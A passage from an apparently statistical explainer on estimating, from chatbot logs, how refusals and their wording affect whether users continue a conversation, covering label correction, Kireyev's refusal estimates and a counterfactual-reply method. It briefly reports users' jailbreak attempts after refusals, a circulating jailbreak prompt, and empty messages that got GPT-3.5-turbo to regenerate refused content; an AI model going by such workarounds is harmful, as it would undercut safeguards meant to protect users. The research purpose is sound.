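One existing tool, LEACE, alters an already computed embedding so that no linear method can recover a chosen concept from it. Using it to remove politeness would restore overlap without requiring a list of polite words.

But confounders, by definition, also predict the treatment. In the invented log, the presence of an alternative raises the chance that a refusal is polite from 20% to 80%, so a tool that removes everything predictive of politeness must also remove the alternative. The polite and curt refusals then look alike, the adjustment changes nothing, and the analyst gets the raw gap of 17 points instead of 5. Neubrander and colleagues saw this in their simulations with word counts. After erasure, almost no propensity scores were extreme, yet the average error was 0.110, the same as with no adjustment.

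### Features without marker words

Masking depends on a list of words that define the treatment. Apologies, hedges and referrals to a named helpline nearly have such a list, but many of the features that people complain about in refusals do not, including condescension, vagueness, preachiness and answering only part of a question. For example, "I could explain how this works, but I doubt that would be wise in your case" is condescending, but no single word makes it so. Deleting "doubt" and "wise" would leave the condescension in place and damage many other sentences.

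Some marker words reveal both the treatment and a confounder. In "I can't help with illegal entry," the word "illegal" gives a reason for refusing, so keeping it reveals the treatment. It also shows what the user asked about, so deleting it hides a confounder. Neubrander and colleagues acknowledge this conflict but leave open how an incomplete word list affects the results.

The overlap penalty requires no word list and, used alone, removed roughly a third of the error in the table, but it isn't guaranteed to work. For features like condescension, comparing pairs of refusals that differ in little else may be more reliable. People can edit refusals to make these pairs, as Tierney and colleagues did, or a model can generate them. Imai and Nakamura develop a method based on generated texts in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Tierney and colleagues object that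 this method relies on an untestable assumption about the model's internal representation.

### When the labels are wrong

All of this assumes the labels are correct. In a log with a million replies, a word list or a language model has to assign them, and it will make mistakes. In Kireyev's data, automated judges disagree about which replies are refusals.

Labeling mistakes shrink the estimated effect if they are unrelated to what users do. Suppose 10% of the replies labeled polite are really curt and 15% of those labeled curt are really polite. Each group then contains some replies that belong in the other, so a true effect of 10 points is estimated as 10 × (1 − 0.10 − 0.15) = 7.5 points. Pryzant and colleagues prove a general version of this result for analyses that adjust for the confounding parts of the text. Without that adjustment, the bias can be of any size. In their simulations,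 estimates became unreliable when fewer than 80% of the labels were correct.

Shrinkage from labeling errors can reverse the sign of the average effect unless the feature helps everyone or hurts everyone. Suppose politeness raises continuation by 10 points for half of the users and lowers it by 6 for the rest, an average gain of 2 points. If the two error rates add up to 60% in the half that benefits and the labels are perfect in the other half, the measured effect is (10 × 0.4 − 6) ÷ 2 = −1 point. This could happen if the two halves write in different languages and the labeling tool works well in only one of them.

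Labeling mistakes that depend on the outcome are worse, since they can make an effect appear where there is none. Suppose there are 500 polite and 500 curt refusals, and 200 users continue after each kind, so politeness makes no difference. The judge, a language model that reads the whole conversation, tends to rate a refusal as harsher when the conversation ends there. It labels 60 of the 300 polite refusals that ended a conversation as curt. Users then continue after 200 of the 440 refusals labeled polite (45.5%) and 200 of the 560 labeled curt (35.7%), a gap of almost 10 points. Showing the judge only the prompt and the reply would prevent this particular mistake.

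### Correcting labels with a hand-coded sample

People can't label a million replies, but they can label a few hundred, and if those are a random sample they reveal what mistakes the machine makes. Two closely related methods, design-based supervised learning and prediction-powered inference, use the sample to correct the full analysis. In both, the analyst computes the desired quantity from the machine's labels and then adds an estimate of the error:

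corrected total = total from machine labels + Σ over hand-coded cases (human label − machine label) ÷ π,

where π is the probability that a case entered the hand-coded sample. On average, the second term equals the machine's total error, so the corrected total is right on average however bad the machine is.

In the example, suppose coders check a random 100 of the 1,000 refusals, so that π = 0.1. In a typical sample they find 6 polite refusals that the judge had labeled curt, all from conversations that ended there. The corrected number of polite refusals is 440 + 6 ÷ 0.1 = 500, and the number after which the user continued stays at 200. The same steps for curt refusals also give 500 refusals, with the user continuing after 200. Both continuation rates are 40%, so the false effect disappears.

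The analyst could instead use only the 100 hand-coded cases and discard the machine's labels. The estimate would still be right on average, but less precise. Its standard error for the share of polite refusals would be about 5 percentage points. The corrected estimate has about half that, because the hand-coded cases are needed only to measure the machine's mistakes. A small hand-coded sample is enough for a precise estimate if the machine is nearly always right, but the machine's labels add little if they are barely better than guesses.

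Prediction-powered inference, in its basic form, assumes that the hand-coded cases are a simple random sample of the same population. Design-based supervised learning lets the researcher choose a different sampling probability for each kind of case, as long as the probabilities are known and none is zero. This matters for refusals because they are rare. If 1% of replies are refusals, a simple random sample of 500 replies would contain about 5. A researcher can sample replies that the machine labels as refusals much more heavily, and dividing by π corrects for this. The sample must still include some replies labeled as answers, or the researcher would not find the refusals that the machine missed.

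Both methods treat the human label as the truth. This is usually reasonable for a label such as "the chatbot declined to help." But two coders may disagree about whether a refusal was condescending as often as two machines do, and the correction then only replaces the machine's judgment with the coders'. Even correct labels do not remove confounding.

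## Comparing refused and answered versions of similar prompts

Even with correct labels, an analyst still has to find answered conversations that resemble the refused ones. To find them, Kireyev relies on sampling randomness, the chance variation in a model's replies to the same input. A language model picks each word fragment at random according to a set of probabilities, so the same request can get "I'm sorry" in one conversation and "Sure" in another. If chance alone decided which of two users got the refusal, comparing what they did next is like comparing the two groups in a small experiment.

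### Chance as a natural experiment

If two people send the same first message to the same version of a model with the same settings, both have the same probability of a refusal, and random sampling determines which reply each receives. One person may be more patient or determined than the other, but those traits can affect the reply only through the message, which is identical. The treatment T is therefore independent of the potential outcomes Y(0) and Y(1), given the exact input, version and settings. This follows from how sampling works and requires no assumption about the users.

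Economists have treated other algorithms as natural experiments. *Algorithm as Experiment* (2021) develops a general method for this and applies it to US relief funding for hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic. The funding had little effect on hospitals' COVID-related activity, while less careful comparisons suggested considerably larger effects. An analyst can use the funding's eligibility rule to calculate how likely each hospital was to qualify. A chat log contains the reply but not the probability of a refusal, so an analyst would have to estimate that probability, for instance by resampling the model if it is still available.

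A model that refuses a prompt once will usually refuse it again if the prompt is repeated. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, five times at each of several temperatures, and labeled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. At temperature 1, between 12% and 24% of prompts received more than one label, depending on the model. At temperature 0, the figure was still 5% to 12%, partly because the automated judge was inconsistent. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, took prompts that seven open models refused when they always chose the most likely next word, and sampled ten replies to each prompt at temperature 1. Only 3% to 17% of these prompts received even one coherent answer.

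Inconsistent replies to the same prompt are also concentrated in certain topics. Larsen's tests counted a prompt as unstable if fewer than 16 of 20 replies had the same label. By that measure, 89% of requests for copyrighted text were unstable, but none of the 15 prompts about self-harm were. Random variation in replies therefore allows many comparisons for some kinds of refusal and almost none for others.

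### From identical prompts to similar ones

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the dataset, reports that some users send identical messages because they paste in jailbreak prompts that circulate online. One of these prompts, "Narotica", appears 3,903 times from 211 users. But exact repeats cover only a small part of the refusals in a log, so Kireyev also compares prompts that are similar but not identical.

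Comparing similar prompts doesn't guarantee that the refused and answered conversations are otherwise alike. For example, one user might ask, "How do I get into my neighbor's phone?" and another might write, "My neighbor died and her family needs her photos. How do I get into her phone?" The chatbot is probably less likely to refuse the second message, and the person who wrote it may be more willing to explain further. A statistical model can treat two such messages as similar even though they differ in ways that affect both the reply and what the user does next.

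T now has to be independent of Y(0) and Y(1) given X, a numerical description of the prompt, instead of given the prompt itself. This is the standard assumption of no unmeasured confounder. It is more plausible here than usual because some of the variation in refusals among similar prompts comes from sampling randomness. The rest comes from differences in wording that X misses, and we can't tell from a log how much of the variation comes from each source.

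### From a log to a dataset

Kireyev turns each conversation into a row of data as follows:

1. A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, labels the first reply as a refusal or not. Where OpenAI's content filter blocks this request, an open classifier called WildGuard supplies the label.
2. An embedding model turns the user's first message into 1,024 numbers. The highest score that OpenAI's moderation tool gives the message becomes the 1,025th.
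3. Conversations with a moderation score of 0.01 or less are dropped. The threshold is low, but most harmless prompts score almost exactly zero.
4. The outcome is re-engagement. Even an empty message counts.

The full dataset has 354,127 English conversations with 15 models. Kireyev estimates a separate effect for each model in each pool of conversations and calls each combination a cell. Nine of the 19 cells come from LMSYS, three from a general sample of WildChat and seven from a WildChat sample of only risky prompts. Within each WildChat cell, at least 99.7% of conversations used the same model version and at least 99.6% used a temperature of 1. LMSYS users could change the temperature, and the log doesn't record it, so users who changed it could differ from those who didn't in both the replies they received and how persistent they were.

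Even a fixed model version can behave differently over time. The refusal rate of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo rose from 8.4% that November to 25.4% the following March. Adding the date to X changed the estimated effects in the three largest cells by at most 0.13 points, which suggests that the description of the prompts already accounted for whatever had changed.

### Four ways to compare

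The simplest of Kireyev's four estimates pairs each refused prompt with an answered one whose moderation score is within 0.1. This produces some strange pairs, such as "Write a python code to destroy world" and a medical exam question about a facial nerve, which are matched because both score around 0.012.

A stricter version also requires the embeddings to be similar. It accepts pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.7 (identical texts score 1 and less related ones score lower) and moderation scores within 0.01 of each other. One resulting pair is two identical requests to Vicuna-13b for a violent speech by a gangster. The user left after the model refused one and continued after it answered the other. Only 61 of the 537 refused prompts in that cell have a match this close.

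The main estimates use a doubly robust method, which keeps every conversation and combines two statistical models. One predicts m₀, the chance that a user with a given prompt would continue after an answer. The other predicts e, the propensity score for a refusal. The effect on the treated (ATT) is

ATT = (1/n) × Σ [T × (Y − m₀) − (1 − T) × (e ÷ (1 − e)) × (Y − m₀)] ÷ p,

where n is the number of conversations and p is the share that the model refused. This has the same form as Gui and Veitch's formula for features of a text, but the predictions now come from the prompt. The formula in the main text of Kireyev's paper is for a different quantity, the average effect over all conversations. The ATT version appears in an appendix, where it reproduces the published result.

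A small example shows what the second half of the formula does. Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 similar prompts, and users continue after 30% of answers and 20% of refusals. The true effect is −10 points. The outcome model wrongly predicts that 34% would continue after an answer, so on its own it would give 20 − 34 = −14 points. The answered conversations expose this error, because only 30% of those users continued. With the correct e of 0.5, each answered conversation has a weight of 1, and the estimate is

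(50 × (0.20 − 0.34) − 50 × (0.30 − 0.34)) ÷ 50 = −0.10.

If the other model is also wrong and gives e = 0.4, the weight is 0.67. The correction is then too small, and the estimate is −11.3 points.

*Semiparametric Inference for Functional Difference-in-Differences* (2026), which applies the same formula to changes over time, derives the exact bias. It is the average of

(error in e) × (error in m₀) ÷ (1 − e),

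divided by p. In the example, that is (−0.1 × 0.04 ÷ 0.6) ÷ 0.5, or −1.3 points. Since the two errors are multiplied, the bias disappears if either model is right, hence the name "doubly robust." The division by 1 − e makes the same errors count ten times as much at an estimated e of 0.95 as at 0.5, so prompts that a model nearly always refuses can ruin an estimate. And the method offers no protection against a confounder missing from X, because both models would lack it.

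The fourth estimate repeats the doubly robust calculation without conversations whose e is below 0.1 or above 0.9.

### One conversation, step by step

Kireyev works through the calculation for one conversation. A user asked the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo to outline an episode in which the heroine of a series based on the Disney film *Encanto* hypnotizes her cousin into acting like a dog. The moderation score was 0.183. The model refused (T = 1) and the user wrote nothing more (Y = 0).

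The user left, so the outcome is 0. The outcome model estimated a 29.3% chance that the user would have continued after an answer. The chatbot refused 16.32% of prompts in this cell, so the conversation contributes (0 − 0.293) ÷ 0.1632, or about −1.8. This lowers the average because an answer might have kept the user in the conversation.

The same prompt appears word for word in ten conversations, of which the model refused nine and answered one. The user who got the answer also left. For that conversation e was 0.497 and m₀ was 0.371, so it contributes

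−(0.497 ÷ 0.503) × (0 − 0.371) ÷ 0.1632,

or about +2.2. The positive sign is a correction. The outcome model expected more people to stay after an answer than did in this case, so it may have been exaggerating the cost of refusals. Averaging the contributions of all 36,410 conversations gives −0.134, a loss of 13.4 percentage points.

The example also shows how rough the predictions are. The two conversations open with identical text, but the estimated chance of refusal was 55.9% for one and 49.7% for the other. Identical prompts can get different estimates because Kireyev makes each prediction with models trained on other parts of the data. Both estimates are far below the actual refusal rate of nine in ten.

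### Counting users instead of conversations

A user who sends the same request 50 times doesn't provide 50 independent pieces of evidence about how people react to refusals. Clustering the standard errors by user treats different users as independent but allows one user's requests to be correlated. This leaves the estimate unchanged and usually widens its confidence interval.

The largest change is for GPT-3.5-turbo on WildChat, where refusals appear to raise re-engagement by 8.2 points. If all conversations were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from 6.0 to 10.3. Clustering by user makes it 6.55 times as wide, from −5.9 to 22.2. Because uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the 29,936 conversations give an estimate about as precise as 700 independent ones would. Across all cells that Kireyev could measure precisely, clustering reduces the number of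 significant losses from nine to seven and removes the only significant gain.

LMSYS has no user identifiers, so Kireyev clusters conversations whose first messages are nearly identical. This barely changes the intervals, which are probably still too narrow because one person can send many different risky prompts.

### What the estimates show

Kireyev considers 13 of the 19 cells precise enough to interpret. Five of the others have fewer than 500 refusals, and the interval for Llama-2-13b-chat is 23 points wide. All the estimates are for models people used between 2023 and 2025.

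| Model | Log | Period | Effect of a refusal, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | WildChat, risky | Apr–Jun 2023 | −17.4 (−28.3 to −6.5) |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 version | WildChat, risky | Nov 2023–Mar 2024 | −13.4 (−19.7 to −7.1) |
| Vicuna-33b | LMSYS | 2023 | −11.9 (−16.0 to −7.7) |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 version | WildChat, risky | Jan–May 2024 | −9.8 (−14.8 to −4.9) |
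| GPT-4o | WildChat, general | Aug–Oct 2024 | −7.6 (−12.6 to −2.7) |
| Vicuna-13b | LMSYS | 2023 | −7.1 (−12.7 to −1.4) |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, risky | Aug 2024–Apr 2025 | −4.9 (−11.5 to +1.8) |
| Koala-13b | LMSYS | 2023 | −3.1 (−6.4 to +0.2) |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky | Aug–Nov 2024 | −2.9 (−4.4 to −1.5) |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, general | Aug 2024–Apr 2025 | −1.0 (−2.4 to +0.4) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | WildChat, risky | Apr–Jul 2025 | −0.2 (−0.7 to +0.3) |
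| Llama-13b | LMSYS | 2023 | +0.3 (−1.2 to +1.8) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | WildChat, risky | Jun 2023–Feb 2024 | +8.2 (−5.9 to +22.2) |

Refusals significantly reduce re-engagement in seven cells, by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points, and have no statistically significant effect in the other six. In those seven cells, refusals removed between 24% and 51% of expected re-engagement. For the March 2023 version of GPT-4, for example, Kireyev's figures imply that about 34% of the users it refused would have written again after an answer, but only about 17% did.

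One of the null results is so precise for the same reason. Only about 2% of the GPT-4.1-mini users who were refused would have continued after an answer, so refusals could have lowered that rate by at most about 2 percentage points. The narrow interval around zero therefore isn't good evidence that users didn't mind being refused.

Koala-13b's raw gap is 21 points, but the adjusted estimates vary widely by method. The doubly robust estimate is a loss of 3.1 points, while matching on the moderation score gives a loss of 16.0 and matching on the embedding as well gives 10.6. Kireyev emphasizes that the doubly robust estimates are usually close to those from the stricter methods, with a median difference of about one point across the 13 cells. That's reassuring about the choice of statistical model, but all four methods would be biased by a confounder missing from X.

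For GPT-4o, refusals are estimated to lower the share of users who continue by 7.6 points in general WildChat traffic and 2.9 points in the risky sample. Kireyev concludes that the effect of a refusal depends partly on who the users are, which is plausible but weakly supported. The intervals overlap, and only about 10% of users in the risky sample would have continued after an answer, compared with 18% in general traffic. Relative to those rates, the losses are much closer, at 29% in the risky sample and 42% in general traffic. The evidence that the loss declined across the three GPT-4 versions, from 17.4 to 13.4 to 9.8 points, is also weak, because the intervals overlap widely and each version served different users in different months.

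Kireyev also splits the refusals of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo at their median length of 349 characters. Short refusals reduce re-engagement by 16.6 points (interval 8.0 to 25.2) and long ones by 9.6 (4.5 to 14.6), so the overall loss isn't confined to one length of refusal. These figures don't establish that explaining a refusal keeps more people in the conversation. Each compares refusals of one length with answers, the intervals overlap here too, and the model may have given short and long refusals to different kinds of request.

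### A second judge

The labels may also introduce error. GPT-5.4-mini and WildGuard agree on 89% of first replies, but the disagreements could matter if soft refusals, which decline part of a request and help with the rest, are hard to classify. Kireyev therefore repeated the analysis with WildGuard's labels alone.

Six of the seven significant losses remained significant. The exception was Vicuna-13b, whose loss fell from 7.1 points to 1.8 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The three GPT-4 losses shrank to 13.8, 11.8 and 6.8 points. These intervals don't account for users who appear more than once, so they are better for checking the size of the estimates than their significance.

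Some of the null results are less certain. Llama-13b is the only model in the study without chat or safety training, and Kireyev suggests that its null result fits the idea that users react to the refusals of safety-trained models. But WildGuard classed 24% of that model's supposed refusals as answers and 28% of its supposed answers as refusals. This disagreement makes the near-zero estimate weak evidence that refusals had no effect, and using WildGuard's labels changes it to a small but statistically significant loss of 2.4 points. For GPT-4o-mini in general traffic, WildGuard classed 82% of the supposed refusals as answers.

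### What people write after a refusal

Kireyev had a language model categorize users' next messages to learn what they did when they continued a conversation. The sample included 3,046 messages that followed refusals and 2,000 that followed answers. The table leaves out empty messages.

| Next message | After a refusal | After an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | 58.3% | 82.8% |
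| Tries to jailbreak or pressure the model | 19.5% | 6.5% |
| Changes the topic | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Complains without trying again | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Thanks, says goodbye or makes small talk | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| Other | 1.5% | 0.8% |

The first row isn't a fair comparison, because after an answer it includes people asking for improvements to that answer. Jailbreak attempts and complaints are easier to compare, and both are much more common after refusals. In total, users pursue the refused request in 78% of the messages that follow a refusal.

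This helps explain the apparent gain for GPT-3.5-turbo. In that cell, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty, compared with at most 5.5% in any other. An empty message makes the model generate another reply, and in a spot check that reply frequently contained the content the model had just refused to provide. The gain also came entirely from short refusals, typically a single stock sentence. These users seem to have learned that such refusals were easy to get around.

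Kireyev argues that the estimated losses are therefore conservative. If most users who stay after a refusal are only trying to get past it, refusals must reduce the number of satisfied users by at least as much as they reduce the number who write again. That is reasonable if the goal is to measure satisfied engagement within the conversation. But an operator worried about customers leaving the product needs to measure a different outcome, and the estimates could easily overstate that loss.

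### Leaving a conversation without leaving the chatbot

A user who gets a refusal can open a new window and paste in the same prompt. The refused conversation then counts as a departure because it ended immediately, even though the user continued in a new conversation.

Users who start again in a new window after a refusal could account for much of the estimated drop in re-engagement. For the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, the estimates imply that refusals cut re-engagement from about 27% to 14%. If 13 users in every 100 refused conversations started over this way instead of replying, the whole drop would consist of people who were still using the chatbot. The estimate would correctly describe the effect on that conversation but would not be evidence that refusals make people stop using the chatbot.

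Restarts appear to be common, since between 77% and 84% of the matched pairs in the three largest WildChat cells come from a single address. In one pair, the same user sent a question about a World War II game twice in one month, with only a whitespace character changed. The model refused once, and that conversation ended. It answered the other time, and the user continued. Kireyev presents this as a clean example of chance, and chance probably did decide the reply. But if the refusal came first, the user may have started the second conversation only because of it. One conversation's treatment would then affect another's outcome, which the method assumes doesn't happen. Clustering corrects the uncertainty for repeated users but doesn't solve this problem.

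In reply to concerns about repeated users, Kireyev pairs each refused prompt with the most similar answered prompt from a different address. The loss for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo grows from 11.9 to 27.6 points, and for the January 2024 version from 3.8 to 10.1. The gain for GPT-3.5-turbo shrinks from 7.0 to 1.9 and is no longer significant. (The starting figures are from the stricter matching method, so they differ from those in the main table.)

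This shows that the losses don't depend on comparing people with themselves. But the new pairing doesn't correct for restarts, because a refused conversation that someone abandoned for a new window still counts as a departure, whichever conversation it is paired with. The new pairs are also less similar and reintroduce differences between users. Someone who habitually opens new windows may get many refusals and rarely reply to them, which could be one reason the losses grew.

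Some of these pairs may still come from one person, since Zhao and colleagues found that some users' IP addresses changed during a conversation. WildChat stored each exchange separately, and the team later joined exchanges into conversations by comparing their content, IP addresses and browser information. If the team failed to join an exchange to its conversation, the user would appear to have left. A more direct test would use WildChat's timestamps to check how often an IP address sends a similar prompt in a new conversation within a few minutes of a refusal, and would count those users as still present.

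### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

No test can show that X contains every confounder, but an analyst can calculate how strong a missing confounder would have to be to explain the result. Kireyev does this with the statistician Paul Rosenbaum's method for matched pairs. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that this method works best for testing the hypothesis that the treatment affects nobody.

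*A First Course in Causal Inference* describes a model in which a number, Γ (gamma), limits how much the odds of refusal can differ between the two prompts in a pair. If Γ = 1, both prompts were equally likely to be the refused one. If Γ = 2, a hidden difference could have made one prompt's odds of refusal up to twice the other's, giving it up to a two in three chance of being the refused one.

Suppose that exactly one user continued in each of 100 pairs, and that the user who got an answer was the one who continued in 70 of them. If refusals had no effect and Γ were 1, a result this lopsided would occur less than once in 10,000 times. If Γ were 1.5, a hidden confounder could raise the answered user's chance of being the one who continued to as much as 60%, and the result could occur about 2.5% of the time. The probability passes the usual 5% threshold when Γ is about 1.6, so the result would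 stop being significant only if a hidden confounder raised the odds of refusal by about 60% within pairs and was closely related to whether users continue.

Kireyev treats values of Γ above 3 as strong. Six of the 13 cells reach this level with at least one of the two matching methods, but only three do so with the stricter one: the March 2023 version of GPT-4 (6.3), the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo (3.3) and GPT-4o in general traffic (3.2). Even these values are probably too high, since the test treats pairs as independent when many come from the same users. The other three cells (Vicuna-33b, Koala-13b and GPT-4o-mini in general traffic) pass only when prompts are matched on the moderation score alone. That method paired a request to destroy the world with a question about a nerve, and confounding from such poor matches can produce a large difference and therefore a high Γ. The doubly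 robust estimates for the last two cells are indistinguishable from zero.

Whether a Γ of 3 is high depends on the confounder. In the earlier invented example, the model refused 75 of 100 prompts with a jailbreak template and 25 of 100 without one, so the odds of refusal were 3 to 1 and 1 to 3, a ratio of 9. If an embedding missed such a template, the remaining confounding could be well above every value that Kireyev reports. However, Γ describes the worst case. *Sensitivity Analysis for matched pair analysis of binary data* (2017) points out that the true Γ is infinite if even one case in the matched sample was certain to be treated, although one such pair would hardly change the result.

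Near-verbatim pairs leave less room for hidden differences in wording. When Kireyev keeps only pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, the loss for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo is 11.7 points, almost the same as the 11.9 from the broader set. For the January 2024 version it is 3.3 points, with an interval that includes zero. A long template can still score above 0.99 after someone changes the few words that matter, so these pairs aren't all true duplicates. But for the November 2023 version, at least, differences in wording are unlikely to explain the whole loss, though restarts in a new window still could.

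### Refusals that leave nothing to compare

The method works best for models that refuse inconsistently. Llama-2-13b-chat's refusals are highly predictable, and its doubly robust estimate is a loss of 24.5 points, which falls to 18.0 when the conversations with the most predictable outcomes are excluded. For Claude-1, an Anthropic model from 2023, the same exclusion reduces the estimated loss from 25.1 to 12.6. An estimate this sensitive to which conversations are included comes mostly from the statistical models. Kireyev acknowledges that the effects can be hardest to measure for the chatbots an operator would most like to check.

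Predictable refusals are a problem in the included cells too. In most WildChat cells, a randomly chosen refused prompt has a higher estimated propensity score than a randomly chosen answered one about 90% of the time. The estimates nominally cover all refusals of risky prompts, but sampling randomness provides direct evidence only about borderline refusals. For the rest, the result depends on the assumption that users react to a firm refusal much as they do to a borderline one.

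Zhao and colleagues found that 88.5% of the user messages that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged in WildChat were sexual, while messages about self-harm were very rare. They also suspect that the service's anonymity attracted people who wanted to discuss things they would avoid on a site that requires an account. The WildChat estimates therefore probably describe mainly how people seeking sexual content reacted when a free, anonymous chatbot refused their requests. Kireyev advises against applying the figures to consumer products and recommends that operators run the analysis on their own logs, where labeling costs about 30 cents per 1,000 conversations.

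## Using the replies the model might have given

Comparisons of similar prompts can be biased by any confounder that the description of the prompts misses. An analyst who can still run the model can instead resend the exact prompt and see what else the model might have replied. If a user got a bare refusal and the model's next reply to the same prompt suggests an alternative, then chance decided which of the two the user read.

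Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026) build an estimator on this idea in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*. They show that one extra reply per conversation can be enough to estimate a feature's effect, even if nobody has measured the confounders.

### What the log has to contain

The method needs three facts about each conversation:

- Y, the outcome, such as whether the user continues.
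- V, which is 1 if the reply the user saw has the feature of interest and 0 if it doesn't.
- V′, the same label for a reply that the model could have sent but didn't.

The analyst also needs the probability that each reply would be sent, unless the two were equally likely. Athey and colleagues call such records logged counterfactual exposures. The method doesn't require knowing how the user would have reacted to the unsent reply, which is unknown. It uses the unsent reply only to help show what kind of conversation this was.

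Each conversation is then a tiny experiment with one participant and two possible treatments. No other user has to face the same two replies. The analyst keeps only the conversations in which one reply has the feature and the other lacks it. If each reply had an even chance of being sent, the effect is

effect = E[Y | V = 1, V′ = 0] − E[Y | V = 0, V′ = 1].

The first term is the average outcome for users who saw the feature but might not have, and the second is the average for users who didn't see it but might have. A user's patience, mood or reason for asking can influence which two replies the model produces, but a coin flip decides which one the user gets. The two groups are therefore alike on average in every respect, recorded or not.

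### An example with refusals

Suppose an operator wants to know whether refusals that offer an alternative keep more users in the conversation. Its log contains 3,125 refused prompts. An analyst sends each prompt to the same model again, repeating until the model refuses, and then records whether the new refusal offers an alternative.

In this invented log, 1,875 prompts are about health and 1,250 are about weapons, but the analyst hasn't recorded the topic. The model offers an alternative in 80% of its refusals about health and 20% of its refusals about weapons. People with health questions continue after 48% of refusals with an alternative and 40% of refusals without one. For weapons, the figures are 28% and 20%, so the true effect of offering an alternative is 8 percentage points for both topics.

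| Refusal the user saw | Fresh refusal | Conversations | User continues | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative | No alternative | 500 | 200 | 40% |
| No alternative | Alternative | 500 | 160 | 32% |
| Alternative | Alternative | 1,250 | 590 | 47.2% |
| No alternative | No alternative | 875 | 190 | 21.7% |

The estimate is the difference between the first two rows, 40 − 32 = 8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.1 to 13.9. Without the fresh refusals, the analyst would have compared 790 of 1,750 users continuing (45.1%) with 350 of 1,375 (25.5%), a gap of almost 20 points.

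A plain difference in means works here because the two refusals are independent draws from the same model. Let q be the chance that a refusal of a given prompt offers an alternative. The probability that the user sees an alternative and the fresh refusal lacks one is q × (1 − q), and the reverse is equally likely. This probability is 16% for both topics, so each group of 500 contains 300 health prompts and 200 weapons prompts.

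The feature can also be refusal. The analyst then draws one fresh reply to each prompt, pairs it with the logged reply, and keeps the pairs with one refusal and one answer. No user reads the fresh replies, so the analyst can learn what the model might have said to a dangerous request without giving anyone dangerous material. But if a model refuses a prompt 90% of the time, only 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of pairs differ, and at 99% only about 2% do. Prompts the model almost always refuses therefore yield few usable pairs, just as they yield few good matches. Fresh replies also don't solve the problem of users who start again in a new window.

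### Why equal pairs have to go

The analysis discards 2,125 of the 3,125 pairs because either both refusals offer an alternative or neither does, so these pairs can't show what difference an alternative makes. Comparing the 1,250 pairs with two alternatives to the 875 with none doesn't isolate that effect either, since 1,200 of the first group are about health and 800 of the second are about weapons. The 25.5-point gap between the groups is mostly due to this difference in topic.

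Leaving the equal pairs in the average as zeros dilutes the estimate. Only 32% of the pairs differ, so an estimate of 8 points would shrink to 2.6. Treating every equal pair as though the user had seen the refusal without an alternative is much worse, because it subtracts the users who continued in those pairs and gives −47 points.

Equal pairs are still useful as a warning of confounding. Among users who saw an alternative, 47.2% continued when the fresh refusal also offered one and 40% when it didn't. Users never read the fresh refusal, so the difference must come from something else, in this case the topic. Athey and colleagues propose this as a placebo test, in which an analyst adjusts for the recorded features of each prompt and then checks whether the unsent reply still predicts the outcome. If it does, the adjustment may have missed a confounder, or the replies that users saw may differ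 in some other way that affects the outcome.

Athey and colleagues don't apply their estimator to real data. They illustrate it algebraically with a lending site where a language model writes pitches for loans and the outcome is whether a reader recommends funding. The site shows more concrete pitches to readers who like concreteness, and those readers are also more generous. A regression of funding on the concreteness of the pitch then converges to

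effect of concrete pitches + η × Cov(V, X) ÷ Var(V),

where V is now the pitch's degree of concreteness, X is the reader's taste for it, and η is the effect of that taste on funding. If taste adds 10 points per unit, and readers who see one more unit of concreteness have half a unit more taste on average, the regression overstates the effect by 5 points. Adding X to the regression removes this error but not the error from a trait that nobody measured. The comparison within pairs avoids both, because a reader has the same traits whichever pitch the site sends.

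### What the 8 points measure

Refusals that offer an alternative may also be longer or warmer, so the 8 points include the effect of everything that usually comes with an alternative in this model's refusals. Athey and colleagues call this kind of bundled effect a conditional treatment-averaged causal effect, because it averages over both the users and the pairs of replies the model generated for them.

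This suits an operator considering steering its model toward offering alternatives. Suppose it generated two refusals each time and, whenever only one offered an alternative, sent that one. In the 1,000 conversations where the two differed in this way, the share of users who continue would rise from 36% to 40%. That is 40 more users, or 1.3% of all 3,125.

An analyst can get closer to the isolated effect of the alternative by keeping only pairs, if there are any, whose two refusals have similar length and tone. How the pairs are chosen has to depend on both replies in the same way. For example, the analyst can split the pairs by the average length of the two refusals, which is the same whichever one the user saw, but splitting them by the length of the refusal the user saw can bring the bias back.

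The estimate also gives more weight to prompts that the model answers inconsistently. If a refusal has a 50% chance of offering an alternative, the analyst keeps half of the pairs. If the chance is 95%, the analyst keeps about a tenth, and if it is 100%, none. So if a model always refers people who mention self-harm to a helpline, the analyst learns nothing about the effect of those referrals.

### When one reply was more likely than the other

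Some systems don't draw their replies independently. A platform might generate two candidate refusals, one that offers alternatives and one that doesn't, and have a ranking model choose between them with some randomness. If the ranking model is more likely to choose the refusal with alternatives for health questions, the two groups will contain different mixes of topics, and a plain difference in means will be biased.

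The right weights follow from a short calculation. Take a user whose two candidate refusals differ, and let p be the probability that the platform sends the one with an alternative. Write Y(1) for what the user would do after that refusal and Y(0) for what they would do after the other. If the platform sends the first, count the outcome as Y ÷ p. If it sends the second, count it as −Y ÷ (1 − p). On average this gives

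p × Y(1) ÷ p − (1 − p) × Y(0) ÷ (1 − p) = Y(1) − Y(0).

Each outcome therefore gets a weight of one divided by the probability of the reply the user saw. If the probability p that a refusal offers an alternative is 0.8, a refusal with an alternative counts 1.25 times and a refusal without one counts 5 times.

Athey and colleagues write these weights in two inconsistent ways. They define P as the probability of the item the user saw, but their first formula divides by P when that item has the feature and by 1 − P when it doesn't. This is correct only if P is the probability of the item with the feature. Their later formulas divide by the probability of the item the user saw, whether or not it has the feature, as the calculation above requires.

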